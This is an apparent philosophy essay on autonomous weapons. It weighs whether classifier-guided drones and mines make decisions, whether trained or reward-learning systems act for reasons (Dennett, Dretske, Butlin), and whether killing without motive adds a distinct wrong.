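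A head teacher could decide at the school gate what to do with each late pupil, or make a rule in September that the gate locks at nine. Either way, the head is responsible when a child has to go home. But under the rule, nobody considers the girl who was late because she had stopped to help an old man who had fallen. Heller and his critics agree that an autonomous weapon, like the lock, decides nothing. Heller concludes that the people who set it up must have made the decision when they did so. Schwarz and Renic conclude that nobody now makes the decision about each target that a person used to make.

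They also reject Heller's comparisons. They argue that newer weapons will identify targets by a much broader set of characteristics than CAPTOR or the Mark 46 did, and will act with far more autonomy. In reconnaissance by fire, a soldier who shoots into a treeline may not know who is there, but understands what it means to kill a person and can take responsibility for it. Knowing a target's characteristics is not the same as having that understanding.

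But the officer who launches a drone also has that understanding. Schwarz and Renic's argument therefore requires that it matter whether the understanding is present at the moment of the attack. One reason it might matter is that circumstances can change between the launch and the strike. Refugees may have climbed into the lorry, for example, and a person on the spot might notice. But this reason counts only to the extent that soldiers notice such changes and act on them. Schwarz and Renic themselves describe how little a person's presence can amount to, citing a report on Project Maven, an American military targeting programme in which a person signs off suggested targets at a rate of up to 80 an hour.

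Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that autonomous weapons should be judged by how well they comply with international humanitarian law compared with human soldiers in the same situation. He asks what the moral argument against them could be if they kill fewer civilians, and he answers the complaint that their errors are unpredictable by asking, "Does that matter to a dead civilian?" On his view, a state may use an autonomous weapon only where it would do at least as well as soldiers, and the state has to prove this. Autonomous weapons could meet that standard in the air and at sea in the near future, but in close fighting in dense cities they may take decades to meet it, or never do so.

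Heller also thinks machines are better suited to the law than critics suppose, because much of it rests on categories that an attacker can see. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even if he has no wish to fight, and a soldier who wants to surrender has not done so until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. Heller calls this the law's "machine logic" and says frightened and tired people could not follow the rules without it, since psychologists have found that people are very bad at reading one another's intentions. He thinks some cases do need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

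Not every legal duty works like this. An attacker also has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and a camera image can't settle that. Visible categories can also fail in the cases that matter most. If the Marine colonel in Somalia had gone by what was visible, he would have fired on the tanks and killed the children inside. One such story can't show that soldiers do better overall, and Heller would point to the many occasions when people in the colonel's position did fire, but it does show that replacing a soldier can lose something useful.

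The evidence that the machines were accurate was weak when the two sides were writing. Schwarz and Renic point out that Heller had relied on companies' own claims. One firm advertised 94.78 per cent accuracy at recognising objects. Another promised "nearly 95%" certainty in a promotional video for a system that detects hidden weapons in places like shopping centres and hotels. Even if true, such figures are of little use for predicting how a system would perform on a battlefield where lorries far outnumber tanks. Heller conceded that people should be sceptical of company claims, but thought armies were more likely to find ways to improve their machines than their soldiers.

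He also said he will join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if autonomous weapons can never comply with the law better than soldiers do. He complains that Schwarz and Renic don't make clear what would change their minds. In places they predict that machines will perform badly, which tests could refute, but elsewhere they say that the gap between machines and people makes such weapons intrinsically evil, which no test could refute. Anyone who holds the second position has to accept that it might lead to more deaths, and needs an argument that the victims are owed a human decision even when a machine would make a better one.

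### Is agency all or nothing?

Robillard's dilemma only works if everything is either an agent or not. His definition of an agent combines responding to moral reasons, bearing responsibility, and having rights or interests, but these don't always go together. A guard dog has interests, and its handler can wrong it by starving it. It also picks out which intruder to bite, by a rule its handler trained into it but could not write down. When it bites a postman, we don't consider it guilty. We ask whether the handler knew it was dangerous and could have kept it on a lead. The dog doesn't fit neatly on either side of Robillard's division, yet responsibility still ends up with a person, as he says it should.

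In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argues that child soldiers make real choices, so a commander who sends them into battle doesn't control what they do, yet they don't understand enough to deserve punishment. The commander lacks this control even if the children are reliable. Sparrow notes that a child assassin might be more likely to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height, but the child could also choose to do something else, which a bomb can't. He concludes that there is a "conceptual space" between mere tools, whose effects are the responsibility of whoever set them in motion, and full moral agents, who are responsible for their own actions. He expected future weapons to enter that space and stay there.

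Robillard could reply that the adult who armed the child is guilty, and few people would excuse a warlord because a ten-year-old had chosen the victim. That is true. But the warlord is plainly guilty of arming the child, and it is less clear who is responsible for the killing of this particular person. So it is coherent to think that something can make choices without being responsible for them, as children do every day.

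This weakens the instrument view less than it weakens Robillard's dilemma. Sparrow put the weapons of 2007 well below the lower edge of his middle space, and a drone whose classifier sorts pictures into a few dozen categories seems to belong there too. A child soldier can be homesick, take pity on a prisoner or run away, but the drone has no comparable capacities, even when its launch crew cannot predict what it will hit. This argument would not apply to a weapon that formed its own goals.

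Organisations may look like another middle case, because a group can reach a result that most of its members oppose. For example, three officers considering a strike vote separately on whether the vehicle is military and whether the area is clear of civilians, and they attack if a majority answers yes to each question. The first officer answers yes to both. The second thinks that the vehicle is military but that there are civilians nearby. The third thinks that the area is clear but that the vehicle is a farm lorry. Each question gets two yes votes, so the strike goes ahead, although two of the three officers think it shouldn't.

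Some philosophers conclude from examples like this that a group can be an agent distinct from its members. Robillard thinks a mismatch between the output and what the people involved intended is an ordinary hazard of acting together, and he says the same about autonomous weapons. The example partly supports him, since we would blame the officers for using a bad voting rule, and a result nobody intended doesn't prove that the system that produced it made its own decision.

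A reader who commented under Robillard's essay raised a different problem. Even if somebody is at fault for every wrongful killing, it may be impossible to find out who. The reader describes a weapon that people have set up in two stages, first to learn from examples and then to fire depending on what it has learned. Neither stage alone is enough to cause a death, and many people have contributed a little to each. The labellers, the engineers, the testers, the officer who launched the weapon and the superiors who approved its use can all blame somebody else. The reader concludes that there may be a practical responsibility gap even if there is no "metaphysical" one, and that the practical gap probably matters more to the public.

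The objection is a good one. Robillard's argument establishes at most that either someone is responsible or the harm was an accident, and a court has to know which. But the same problem arises when a bridge collapses. Dozens of engineers and contractors can be involved, and it sometimes takes years to work out who was at fault. Looking closely at the organisation behind the weapon, as Robillard advises, is also the right way to close a practical gap, but it works only if the organisation has kept good records and is willing to hand them over.

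### If the weapon is only a tool, is a better trigger simply better?

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the American weapons company Anduril, thinks an autonomous weapon is only a tool of the people who set it up. In a talk at Pepperdine University in October 2024, he responded to critics who say a robot should never decide who lives and who dies. According to Gizmodo's *'I'm a Propagandist'*, he asked what moral high ground there was in a landmine that can't distinguish "a school bus full of kids" from a Russian tank. He repeated the comparison on television in May 2025, according to CBS News' *Tech billionaire Palmer Luckey wants to remake the U.S. military*, and said the choice was between "smart weapons and dumb weapons", not between smart weapons and none.

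Luckey's company, Anduril, was more cautious. Slashdot's *Silicon Valley Is Debating If AI Weapons Should Be Allowed To Decide*, which reproduces part of a TechCrunch report, quotes an Anduril spokesperson as saying that Luckey had not meant that robots should be programmed to kill people on their own. The spokesperson also said that when Luckey's co-founder spoke of keeping a responsible party "in the loop", he meant that someone must be accountable, not that a human should always make the decision. Luckey told his Pepperdine audience that he was a propagandist who would put forward only his own version of things, and he makes his living by selling these weapons. These are reasons to check his argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

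Much of the instrument view seems right. Suppose an army is certain to mine a particular road, and an engineer offers to replace the mines' pressure plates with a classifier that ignores most buses. Both devices are tools. The same people have decided to attack the same kind of target, and the classifier would help them hit fewer of the wrong vehicles. Anyone who objects that the new mine "decides" whom to kill would have to explain why keeping the pressure plates is better.

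But the comparison with a mine favors the classifier, because a mine is one of the worst triggers. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow argues that part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines is that nobody takes responsibility for who dies, so each civilian death is "mere accident". People who object to mines for this reason will not think better of a weapon just because it improves on one. They will want it compared with a pilot who looks at a vehicle before attacking.

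Luckey's comparison also assumes that the army would otherwise have laid mines. The fleet of drones that made about 20 wrong attacks in the countryside may still be far better than mines on every road there. But if the army would otherwise have left a district full of civilians alone, or sent piloted drones that made five mistakes there, then the smarter trigger has led to more wrong attacks. A more discriminating weapon is easier to justify, so armies may use it in places where they would not have used a cruder one.

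Defenders of the instrument view still have no reason to be lenient toward the people who use such weapons. If the drone decides nothing, an officer who launches it knowing that about half its attacks will be wrong has accepted twenty wrong attacks, and can no more blame the software for them than a soldier who mined the road could blame the pressure plate.

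## Does training give the classifier reasons of its own to fire?

An engineer who connects a pressure plate to a detonator knows why a heavy vehicle should set off the mine, but no engineer has the same knowledge of a trained classifier, because training determined which features of a picture raise its score. Defenders of the instrument view think this changes nothing important, since people chose the training pictures and launched the drone. But according to one theory in the philosophy of mind, learning distinguishes an animal that acts for a reason from a switch that merely closes. If that theory is right, a drone might attack a lorry for a reason of its own, much as an animal does when it acts on what it has learned.

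A soldier who fires for a reason usually believes something, such as that a vehicle is an enemy tank, and wants something, such as to keep it from reaching a bridge. Whether a drone could have anything like a belief or a desire depends on what beliefs and desires are, and philosophers disagree even about whether a thermostat has them.

### The thermostat that believes the room is warm

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes different ways we predict things. A cook uses rough physics to predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner. We predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven by assuming that it does what its makers designed it to do, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. We predict what people will do by working out what they ought to believe and want in their position and expecting them to act accordingly, which Dennett calls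 the intentional stance. It also works on a chess computer, which leaves your knight alone because it "knows" that it would lose a rook by taking it, and on a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough.

Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in great detail is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". He sees a very large difference of degree between thermostats and people, but no point between them at which real belief suddenly begins.

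On this view, we could say that a mine wants to destroy heavy vehicles and believes that one is on top of it. But the mine's specification already gives the force that sets it off, so attributing beliefs to it doesn't help us predict anything new. Attributing beliefs to the drone is more useful. A tank crew might pile branches on the turret so that the drone won't realise what it is looking at, and no specification could have told them whether that would work. Predictions made this way will sometimes fail, because a classifier that can mistake a turtle for a rifle doesn't make the same mistakes as a rational observer. The drone still has a better claim to beliefs than the mine, but the difference is one of degree.

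Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, thinks we can learn something from describing thermostats as if they had beliefs and wants, but that these descriptions are false. We can replace "the thermostat tries to keep the room near 68 degrees" with "the switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70", which covers all the same behaviour without mentioning a goal. Talk of beliefs and wants is justified when no single mechanism covers the behaviour, as with an animal that finds food by sight, smell or sound and digs, climbs or chases to get it. Bennett treats this as a matter of degree.

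The pressure plate clearly fails Bennett's test. The drone is a harder case because no simple visual feature unites all the pictures that make it dive, and Bennett allows that an animal with only one kind of movement can pass if it responds to a wide enough variety of cues. But the cues have to be evidence that the movement will achieve the goal. The classifier's pictures are evidence only that a tank is there, and it has learned nothing about what diving does to tanks. The drone also doesn't pass just because nobody can read its rule from the weights, since Bennett's test depends on whether there is a single mechanism, even if nobody has found it.

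### Who connected the switch?

Fred Dretske, another American philosopher, thought that Dennett's kind of account couldn't explain what thought is. In an essay partly reproduced in *Robot Intentionality III*, a course page from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, he compares explaining the mind to writing a recipe. A recipe for candy can't have candy as an ingredient, and an explanation of thought can't rely on somebody taking a stance towards a thing, because taking a stance is already thinking. On this view, if a drone has a reason to fire, it must have one because of how it works or how it came to work that way, whether or not anyone finds it useful to say so.

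Dretske's account in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) starts from two kinds of cause. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates them with a household thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature drops below 68 degrees. The drop is the triggering cause. The thermostat turns on the heater and not the washing machine because someone wired it to the heater, which Dretske calls the structuring cause.

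He argued that when an animal learns, no person has to connect its internal states to its behavior. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, describes a hungry rat in a box with a light and a bar. Pressing the bar releases food only while the light is on. Some state of the rat's brain, C, occurs when the light is on, but at first C doesn't make the rat press the bar. After training, it does. Training connected C to pressing the bar because C indicated that the light was on, which was when pressing released food.

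For Dretske, C now has the function of indicating that the light is on, much as the metal strip in a thermostat has the function of indicating the temperature. But C got its function from the rat's own learning rather than from a designer. Dretske counts C as a belief, or at least the beginnings of one. It can be false, if something else produces it when the light is off, and what it is about helps explain what the rat does, in the way that reasons explain what people do.

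The mine explodes when its plate is pressed down, which indicates that something heavy is above it. It works this way because an engineer who knew that tanks are heavy designed it to. The weight of tanks affected the design only through the engineer's knowledge, so the mine is like the thermostat in this respect.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, applies Dretske's conditions to AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. The conditions are that an internal state correlates with some feature of the surroundings, and that the system learns to produce a certain output in that state partly because of the correlation. Butlin argues that AlexNet meets them. After some training, a particular pattern of activity tends to occur in the network when a picture shows a panda. Training favours the weights that give the right answers, so the pattern comes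 to produce the output "panda" because it correlates with pandas.

A classifier that has learned to label tanks meets these conditions in the same way. No engineer had to know which shapes its "tank" pattern responds to. It differs from the mine in having learned its response rather than being wired by an engineer, and this would be true however accurate either device was. That makes it a good candidate for a difference in kind.

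Dretske would have resisted this conclusion. Butlin points to a 1993 article in which Dretske held that genuine intelligence can't be artificial, because nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Yet Dretske's own book had discussed learning in artificial networks. Butlin doesn't think AlexNet is an agent either, and concludes that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet.

### Whose purpose is it?

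People labelled every picture used to train the classifier, so human knowledge shaped it. It therefore doesn't learn about tanks in quite the way the rat learns about the light.

In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) makes the same point as the instrument view, using the example of factory robots that redesign a car when a part is missing. Calderonio argues that the robots did not decide to adapt, because their program had allowed for it from the beginning.

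But a purpose that comes from outside can still become one's own. An experimenter set up the rat's box, and children learn most of what they care about from their parents. The better objection is that the experimenter used a hunger the rat already had, and the classifier has nothing like hunger. Dretske's theory requires something of this kind because, as *Dretske and the causality of reasons* explains, it holds that a belief leads to behaviour only together with a motivational state, or desire. In Ludwig's summary, a basic desire for something is a tendency to form connections that lead to it. The rat has such a tendency for food. The classifier's nearest equivalent is the procedure that adjusts the weights to bring the score closer to the label, but that procedure is in the training program, which stays on the engineers' computers.

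That is why it matters that engineers usually fix the weights before the drone flies. The rat will eventually stop pressing the bar if the food stops coming, but if a fleet of drones hits nothing but tractors all winter, the drones launched in spring will be just as likely to hit tractors unless someone retrains them. Butlin argues that fixing the weights doesn't undo what learning did, so an output counts as an action if the right sort of learning produced it, even if the system can no longer learn. That seems right for beliefs, since someone whose brain injury prevents them from learning anything new can still act on what they learned before, but that person also still wants things.

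Another problem is that, in a drone with a hand-written firing rule, training connected a pattern to the label "tank", and a programmer connected the label to the attack. An officer could add "lorry" to the list of targets, and the drone would then go after lorries using the same classifier. Arms inspectors could use the classifier to count tanks without harming anyone.

In one way this makes the label more like a belief. Ludwig objects to Dretske that beliefs, unlike the rat's C, aren't tied to particular movements. Someone who believes that you have insulted them may hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else they believe and want. The label "tank" can also lead to different results, depending on the rest of the system. But the rule "attack tanks" serves as the desire, and a programmer supplied it. At most, the drone has something like its own belief that there is a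 tank below, while the reason for destroying the tank is still the army's.

This objection doesn't apply to an end-to-end network, in which training connects the camera image directly to "fire" or "hold fire". Dretske's conditions then hold for the firing itself. Whether the reason is the network's own is less clear. If it learned by copying recordings of human gunners, its standard of success is whatever the gunners did, and their reasons affected it only through those recordings.

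### What would the drone believe?

Suppose a drone dives at an inflatable decoy. If it mistook the decoy for a tank, the drone made an error, but if it correctly detected something tank-shaped, the error was made by the people who thought that detecting tank-shaped things was good enough.

Stich raises the same problem with butterflies. Birds learn to avoid monarchs, which taste foul, and viceroys look like monarchs but lack the substance that causes the taste. Where there are no viceroys, the state that makes a bird avoid a butterfly indicates a monarch. Where both are common and the bird can't tell them apart, it indicates only "monarch or viceroy". Where there are just a few viceroys, there seems to be no principled way to decide which of the two it indicates. By this reasoning, what the drone "believes" could depend on how many decoys were in its training footage.

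On the strictest reading of "indicate", the drone's state doesn't indicate tanks. Ludwig reports that Dretske required the thing indicated to have a probability of 1 when the sign occurs. With the error rates from the earlier countryside example, the label "tank" would be right about 98 per cent of the time on training pictures if half of them showed tanks, but only about half the time in the countryside. Dretske could reply that a sign only has to be reliable in an animal's natural habitat. For the classifier, that habitat would be the training pictures, not the places where the army fights.

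Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to build representation out of correlation and function fails, but that the failure points towards a better theory. Ludwig doubts that a system's history matters in the way Dretske thinks, because we would still explain someone's actions by citing their reasons even if we were convinced they had come into existence five minutes ago. He also thinks the theory gets the order wrong. C comes to represent the light only once it has started to make the rat press the bar, so what C represents can't be what connected it to pressing.

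The example of the five-minute-old person seems to me the most damaging for the claim about weapons. If engineers wrote by hand the same weights that training would have produced, a drone using them would behave exactly like a trained one. It is hard to believe that only one of the two would have reasons. Butlin accepts that history matters even in cases like this, partly because thermostats and plants would count as agents if learning were not required. That shows we need some way to exclude thermostats, but a test of what a system can do now might exclude them too.

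### Learning from results

Butlin adds a condition to Dretske's, based on how machines learn from reward. In reinforcement learning, the system receives a number, the reward, after each action, rather than the correct answer. Each action also affects what the system senses next, so it has to learn which actions put it in a good position later.

Suppose engineers train a drone in a simulator, giving it 1 point for hitting a lawful target, −9 for hitting anything else, and 0 for every other move. The drone detects a distant shape, and 80 per cent of such shapes are tanks. Diving immediately scores 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, and flying away scores 0. Circling for a closer look also scores 0 in itself, but it is the best move if the drone can then identify the shape, because it can dive at a tank and fly away from a lorry.

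A method called Q-learning can discover this. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move it shifts the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward it just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action there, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Say that γ is 0.9, and that the drone has already learned that diving at a clearly visible tank is worth 1. The first time it circles and finds a tank, the formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so its estimate for circling rises. When it finds a lorry, the best move is to leave, which is worth 0, and the estimate falls. Over many flights the estimate settles around 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The drone now circles because of what circling leads to.

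According to Butlin, this makes the system an agent in a minimal sense. A classifier trained on labels can't learn to act for the sake of what comes later, because its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. The same is true of an end-to-end network that engineers reward for firing or holding fire on separate still pictures. A network that learned to copy the circling drone wouldn't be an agent either, even if it flew identically, because it learned only to match outputs to inputs.

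Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that these systems can do more if they use a model of their surroundings to search ahead. It may be reasonable to say that such systems act for reasons. The drone in the example circles out of something like habit. A drone that searched ahead might predict that the shape would disappear behind trees if the drone waited, compare that with what would happen if it circled, and choose on that basis.

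Some writers disagree that the training method settles the matter. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, an online essay, recommends the neutral word "policy" for whatever comes out of reinforcement learning, and reserves "agent" for policies found to do something like planning towards a goal they represent internally. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, also defines an agent by its internal architecture, which must be capable of a certain kind of process. An investigator applying Butlin's test to a weapon needs the training records, whereas one applying the essay's test must work out what thousands or millions of weights do.

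A classifier trained only on labels fails both tests. In Butlin's terms it has a function but no goal, like a heart, which can work well or badly but isn't trying to achieve anything. The drones described in Ukraine seem to use this kind of classifier. A Ukrainian expert said the Russian drone had trained in virtual reality, but that doesn't show otherwise, because a simulator can produce labelled pictures as well as rewards.

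### A reason to fire and a moral reason

Suppose a future drone, trained by reward and able to search ahead, did fire for reasons. That would matter, because philosophers widely accept a close connection between acting intentionally and acting for reasons, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. "It dived because it took the vehicle for a tank" might then be literally true. But the rat also has a reason in this thin sense, and nobody would blame it for pressing a bar, even if the bar set off a bomb. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, treats it as a further question whether an agent built on reinforcement learning can be morally responsible.

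Jacob Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, describes part of what is missing. Someone who makes a moral judgment can step back from what they want to do and ask whether it would be right, but a system trained to maximise a fixed reward can't step back from that goal. Sparks thinks a system trained to predict people's moral judgments has the same problem and would also risk locking in the opinions of one time and place. He sees no reason to think a machine capable of moral judgment is impossible, but nobody yet knows how to build one.

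Better labels wouldn't give the classifier reasons of its own. Engineers could show a drone thousands of pictures of lorries carrying refugees, all labelled "hold fire". If training went well, some state inside the drone would indicate refugees and make it hold fire, which could save many lives. The presence of refugees is a moral reason not to attack, but the drone would respond to it only as it responds to a turret, as something that goes with a label. If the labellers had marked the same pictures "fire", the same training would have produced a drone that attacked refugees and had no way to question the labels. People also absorb terrible ideas from their teachers, but some of them come to question what they learned.

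A thin reason isn't a motive either, if a motive is something like hatred, fear or a sense of duty. The reward-trained drone doesn't hate the tank's crew or feel a duty to defend a country. It dives because diving in similar situations earned rewards in a simulator, and it will keep diving in combat, where it gets no rewards.

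## Is it worse to be killed by something that has no motive?

A drone's lack of motive could count in its favour, since hatred, fear and revenge lie behind many of the worst things soldiers do. Yet many people think it is worse to be killed by a machine that feels nothing than by a soldier who has feelings. If they are right, a driver killed by a mine, whose pressure plate also feels nothing, suffers the same extra wrong as a driver picked out and killed by a drone, unless something about the classifier makes the lack of motive matter more.

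The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) that whether a killer has a motive matters a good deal. Most objections to autonomous weapons at the time concerned faults that engineers might one day fix, such as mistaking lorries for tanks. They wanted objections that would still apply however good the machines became. They also hoped to avoid condemning driverless cars, but admitted that they might not be able to.

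### Moral judgement and written rules

One of their arguments is that an autonomous weapon could exercise moral judgement only if its programmers wrote that judgement down as a complete set of rules. They hold that moral judgement doesn't reduce to rules, so no autonomous weapon can exercise it. They say that, if they are correct, this is true of every future machine, "in every possible world where there are minds and morality". John Danaher lays the argument out in steps in *Should we stop killer robots* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015). He notes that they spend most of their effort on the claim about morality and treat the claim about programming as fairly obvious.

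They draw on John McDowell for the claim about morality. He wrote in 1979 that however subtle a moral code was, applying it mechanically would sometimes strike us as wrong. Suppose the rule is to fire on anyone in enemy uniform who has not surrendered, and a boy appears in his dead father's army coat. We can add an exception for children, but some fifteen-year-olds in uniform carry grenade launchers, so that exception needs an exception too. Jonathan Dancy goes further and holds that moral judgement always depends on the particular case, not on general principles. For example, the fact that a man is running is a reason not to shoot him if he is running home, but a reason to shoot him if he is running towards a machine gun.

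Danaher replies that machine learning may avoid the problem, because programmers can have a machine infer principles from many sample cases instead of writing the principles themselves. Suppose engineers asked experienced officers to label a million recorded situations "fire" or "hold fire" and trained a network to match their labels. Nobody would have written the rule down, so the argument fails if it is about what people can write.

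But McDowell's complaint was about applying a code mechanically, and a network with fixed weights does that. The same picture always goes through the same calculation and gets the same score. The network is itself a code, with millions of terms that nobody can read. So a defender of the argument could say that no fixed calculation of any length captures moral judgement. That would answer the objection from machine learning, but it is a much stronger claim, and Danaher thought even the weaker version too uncertain to rely on.

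The objection that a drone has no moral judgement applies equally to a mine, because a pressure plate has none either. It counts against a weapon only if the weapon needs moral judgement, and the philosopher Susanne Burri denies that it does. In a passage quoted in *A case for "killer robots"*, she replies that a conscientious commander can limit the weapon to places where something it can recognise is enough to make an attack permissible. Laying CAPTOR mines in deep water followed the same principle, because the commander had already done the moral thinking and the mine only had to tell one sound from another.

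Purves, Jenkins and Strawser distinguish three kinds of mistake a soldier can make: getting the facts wrong, such as taking a camera for a gun; weighing them badly, such as thinking a minor target worth a dozen civilian lives; and judging correctly but firing a moment too late. They accept that machines could make far fewer mistakes of fact and timing, even if they made no moral judgements. Danaher compares a soldier who has sound moral judgement but picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time with a weapon that has no moral judgement but picks the wrong target 5 per cent of the time. In a hundred attacks, the soldier would wrongly attack fifteen more targets than the weapon. Anyone who still prefers the soldier needs a reason other than which targets get hit.

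### The sociopath and the racist

Their reason is that a soldier ought to do the right thing for the right reasons. They ask us to imagine a sociopath who joins the army of a country defending itself against invasion. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he never sees the fact that an act will hurt someone as a reason not to do it. He follows the laws of war strictly because those are his orders. They also imagine a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group and gets his chance when that group's country invades his own. He too kills only enemy soldiers and never uses more force than the law allows.

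Both men do what a good soldier would do, but most of us would be uneasy about sending either of them to the front. Since nothing is wrong with their conduct, the unease must come from their reasons. The just war tradition has long treated reasons as important. Augustine, the fifth-century bishop who did much to found it, cared about the spirit in which a soldier fights as well as whether the war is justified.

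The three philosophers think an autonomous weapon is in the sociopath's position or a worse one. Unlike Dennett, they doubt that a computer can have beliefs and desires, or even treat a fact as a reason for what it does, partly because both probably require consciousness. Two of them, Purves and Jenkins, returned to the comparison in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, written with Skerker. They argue there that the sociopath at least values his own life, though he fails to extend that concern to others, while the machine has no concern even for itself.

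Armies already contain some sociopaths because recruiters can't screen all of them out. The 2015 paper compares using autonomous weapons to a government deliberately filling its army with sociopaths, which is different from foreseeing that a few will get in.

The paper also connects the case to Bernard Williams's story of Jim, a traveller who comes upon twenty prisoners facing a firing squad. The captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim probably should. But he objected that utilitarianism, the theory that we should always produce the best total result, makes the answer look obvious when it ought to trouble anyone who has to give it. The sociopath finds such answers easy, while a drone doesn't find them easy or hard.

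It isn't clear, though, that our unease about the sociopath concerns the people he kills. In real life we would worry about what he might do once he had no orders, and we may still feel that worry even though the example stipulates that he always obeys. We may also be judging him as a human being who ought to care and doesn't, a criticism that doesn't apply to a drone.

Motives sometimes change what one person does to another. If a friend visits you in hospital only to be mentioned in your will, you have lost something even if you never find out, because the friendship was the point of the visit. But a surgeon who operates well hasn't wronged the patient by doing it only for the money. Whether the argument from right reasons works depends on whether killing in war is more like the visit or the operation. To a soldier under fire, it looks more like the operation, because the enemy needs him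 stopped and the gunner's good motives would do him little good.

Another difficulty with the objection, as Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge, is that it "cuts both ways". A weapon that can't kill for the right reasons can't kill for the wrong ones either, such as racism. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, concern about motives would be a reason to replace them with machines.

*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (Young, 2022) argues that it is better to deploy weapons incapable of acting for the wrong reason than ordinary troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Only ideal soldiers would do better. The strength of this claim depends on how often ordinary soldiers act for the right reason. Suppose a killing by a motiveless weapon scores 0, a killing for the right reasons scores 1, and a hateful killing scores −h. If nine in ten killings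 by soldiers are for the right reasons and one is from hatred, the soldiers average 0.9 − 0.1h. The weapons then do better only if h is more than 9, meaning that hatred is more than nine times as bad as good reasons are good. If half the killings were hateful, h would only have to exceed 1. Many soldiers probably kill from habit, fear or loyalty to the people beside them, and it is hard to say how to score those killings.

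### A mine that can tell a tank from a lorry

In a note to the 2015 paper, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser consider a case that comes close to settling what a classifier adds. Suppose engineers gave a landmine sensors and software so that it went off only under lawful targets. Would the argument from right reasons oblige armies to keep using the old kind? Purves and his coauthors accept that the new mine faces at least one serious objection that the plain mine escapes, because only the new one "would choose whom to kill", and it would do so without the right reasons. But the objection is pro tanto, so other considerations can outweigh it, and the new mine would be a moral improvement because it would spare civilians.

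The road in the earlier example carries 20 tanks and 400 civilian vehicles heavy enough to press the plate down, and has enough mines for all of them. Plain mines destroy all 420. If each mine has a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of tanks and mistakes 2 per cent of other vehicles for tanks, the mines destroy 19 tanks and 8 civilian vehicles. Suppose that destroying one civilian vehicle is a wrong of size 1, and that each attack a machine "chose" adds an extra wrong of size w. The total wrong is then 400 for the plain mines and 8 + 27w for the discriminating mines. The extra wrong would therefore have to be more than about 14.5 times as bad as blowing up a civilian vehicle and its innocent driver to justify preferring the plain mines.

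Against soldiers the same objection could tip the balance. If a patrol watching that road would destroy 19 tanks and 10 lorries, the discriminating mines do better only if w is below 2/27, or about 0.07. A small special wrong is then enough to favour the patrol. (Anyone who denies that wrongs of this sort add up will reject the sum, but the authors' talk of outweighing suggests that they think something like it makes sense.)

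However, it is doubtful that w is above zero. Suppose the engineers keep the pressure plate and add the classifier so that it can only block the explosion. This mine destroys only vehicles that the plain mine would also have destroyed. Without the classifier, the same tank crews would have died, along with the drivers of 392 more lorries. The crews therefore seem to have no complaint that they wouldn't also have had against the plain mine.

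Sparing some people can give others a new complaint. If a lifeboat picks up only first-class passengers, those left in the water can complain that the choice was unfair, which they couldn't have done if no boat had come. A tank crew can hardly make the same complaint about a weapon that destroys tanks and spares lorries.

The argument depends on what "choose" means. In an interview with Ethics & International Affairs, Sparrow said that writers on the subject disagree about what it means for a weapon to choose its targets, though the basic idea is that in some sense the weapon determines who lives or dies. If choosing only means responding to some things and not others, then a plain anti-vehicle mine also chooses, since it ignores people on foot, and a coin-sorting machine chooses coins. On this reading, the note's claim that only the discriminating mine chooses is wrong.

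If choosing means deciding what to do in the light of reasons, the discriminating mine doesn't choose either, and by the paper's own account it can't. The paper criticises an earlier one by Sparrow for assuming that intelligent machines would have beliefs and desires. Without beliefs or desires, a mine prefers tanks to lorries only in the sense that a sieve prefers gravel to sand.

A wolf chooses the weakest elk in a herd without having moral reasons, so, like the child soldier, it is a counterexample to Robillard's charge of incoherence. But the wolf is hungry, believes (or does something very like believing) that this elk is slow, and will change its mind if the elk turns and fights. It can choose without moral reasons because it has reasons of another kind. The argument requires an example of something that chooses without any reasons at all, and neither the wolf nor a child soldier is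 one.

A drone that had learned from rewards to circle a distant shape before deciding whether to attack might, at a stretch, belong with the wolf, but the discriminating mine, whose classifier was trained on labels, does not. The objection applies better to weapons that nobody has yet shown to be in use.

The objection to a mine with a classifier might work better as a claim that a person should choose the target and now nobody does, rather than that the mine chooses it. Schwarz and Renic answered Heller in roughly this way. But nobody chooses among the vehicles that pass a mine without a classifier either. The classifier at least makes the explosion depend on whether the vehicle is a tank, which a decent person would also have considered.

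### What enemies owe each other

Sparrow's objection from respect doesn't depend on the weapon's reasons in the same way. He thinks soldiers enter the relation Nagel required when they ask whether someone has become a fair target, for instance by being a combatant. His reason is that recognizing that someone might have a right not to be attacked already means treating them as a person.

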